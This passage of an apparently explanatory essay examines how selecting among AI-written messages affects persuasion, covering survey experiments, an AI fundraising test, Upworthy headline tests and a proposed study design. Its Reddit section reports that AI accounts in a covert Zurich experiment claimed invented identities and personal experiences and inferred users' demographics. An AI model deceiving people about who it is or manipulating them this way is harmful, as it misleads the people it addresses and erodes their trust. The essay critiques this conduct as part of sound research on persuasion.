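Whether the extra claims exploited a weakness depends on why they worked, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim may have added a little to the case, as it should for a reasonable listener if the claim is true. People may also have taken a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing them, which looks more like a weakness in reasoning that a sender could exploit. Or hearing more claims may have made a person more likely to come across one that mattered to her. A chatbot that offers 37 claims can let the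 listener find that one herself, whereas the campaign office had to guess which argument would succeed and discard the others.

The researchers also considered whether long, rapid messages left people too little time to think of objections. They expected opinions formed that way to fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. When they contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

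In a separate experiment, the AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, they gave 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser, than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Although the AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, participants rated it higher than the fundraisers on every persuasive method the researchers asked about, including stirring their emotions and making them anticipate regret. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they are weak evidence about which methods the AI used.

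### Ranked replies on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, didn't know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

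*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, reports that language models wrote 16 replies to each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account run by the researchers posted the winner. Choosing one reply from 16 is 4 bits of selection, about as much as Hackenburg and colleagues used for each reply in 2025, though the model that judged the replies here had not been trained on measured changes of opinion.

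| How the models wrote the replies | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| From the post alone | 17% |
| With a profile of the person who wrote the post | 18% |
| After training on past replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary human replies, for comparison | 3% |

We can't tell from these figures how much the ranking helped, because every AI reply had won a tournament. The human replies are also an imperfect comparison, since the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human writers. The model trained on successful replies did worst. Copying past successes was less effective than one might expect, as it was for the Llama models that imitated persuasive conversations. But the other two conditions drew on three different models, so training may not explain the whole difference.

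*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiment's serious ethical failings. Nobody on the forum had consented to take part or knew that a machine was writing to them. For some replies, a language model had inferred a person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The AI accounts used invented identities, including that of a trauma counselor, and at least some had instructions not to prioritize ethical considerations.

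A university ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers said one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. They contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning.

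Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of them and found that the language model claimed a personal or professional identity in 43%. They classified 65% as appealing to personal experience, which a language model could not have had. An invented identity deceives readers about who is speaking and why they should believe the speaker, so most reason-based accounts would count such comments as manipulative.

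It is less clear that selection produced the deception. The models may have often invented identities in their drafts, or the tournament may have favored the drafts that contained them. Checking the 15 rejected replies to each post would help settle this. If 43% of those also claimed an identity, the ranking had little effect on how common these claims were. If only 10% did, selection made them about four times as common.

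### Headlines with the rejected versions kept

Editors at the American website Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, sometimes with different pictures, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Keeping the best of four versions is 2 bits of selection. *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which Matias and colleagues published in 2021, contains 32,487 of these experiments, including the losing versions.

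Using the archive, Robertson and colleagues found in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. An editor who kept choosing the headlines that got the most clicks would therefore end up with somewhat more negative ones, whether or not she wanted them. A language model trained on those headlines could also learn to write more negative ones.

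The tests have an advantage over most of the AI studies because real readers chose among known alternatives for their own reasons. But a click is a small response, and a negative headline can accurately summarize bad news. Determining whether selection made the headlines more misleading would require comparing the winning and losing headlines with their stories.

### An experiment that would isolate selection

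Most of these studies changed the sender's instructions, message length or tactics, which can all alter a message without any search for one that gets a particular response. The main exception is the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who used a reward model to select messages. But they compared only one amount of selection with none, and they mainly used accuracy to judge whether the messages had become worse.

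A better test could use the donor campaign. A single model would write 1,024 appeals of 100 words from the same instructions, and the researchers would repeat this for many causes. Some participants would read a draft chosen at random. Others would read the draft with the most predicted sign-ups out of 4, 32 or 1,024, corresponding to 2, 5 or 10 bits of selection. Everything else would stay the same.

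The highest-scoring drafts might win only because they are easier to read, so another group should get the clearest of 1,024 drafts. If those letters taught readers just as much and contained fewer falsehoods or appeals to guilt than the letters chosen for sign-ups, the difference would have come from selecting for the response rather than from selection in general. It would also help to send one group the drafts that most discouraged people from registering. Comparing these with the letters chosen for sign-ups would show which facts each set tended to leave out.

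Besides counting sign-ups and false statements, the researchers would need to ask readers what they had learned about the drawbacks of joining, since an appeal can mislead by omission. People who didn't know how each letter was chosen could count the appeals to guilt or fear. The researchers could then show readers the omitted facts and ask whether they still agreed with their decision.

A second version could require all 1,024 drafts to state the same facts. Any extra sign-ups would then come from wording, order and tone. If selection raised sign-ups in the first version but not in this one, its effect would come mainly from the choice of facts.

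Measuring the effects on readers would take many participants. In Shen and colleagues' study, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a study would need roughly 7,600 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two groups. Detecting a difference as large as the 2.32 points in the Llama experiment would take about 1,400 per group. Changes in the letters themselves would be much easier to study, because researchers could check thousands of winning and losing drafts for falsehoods, omissions and appeals to guilt without sending them to anyone.
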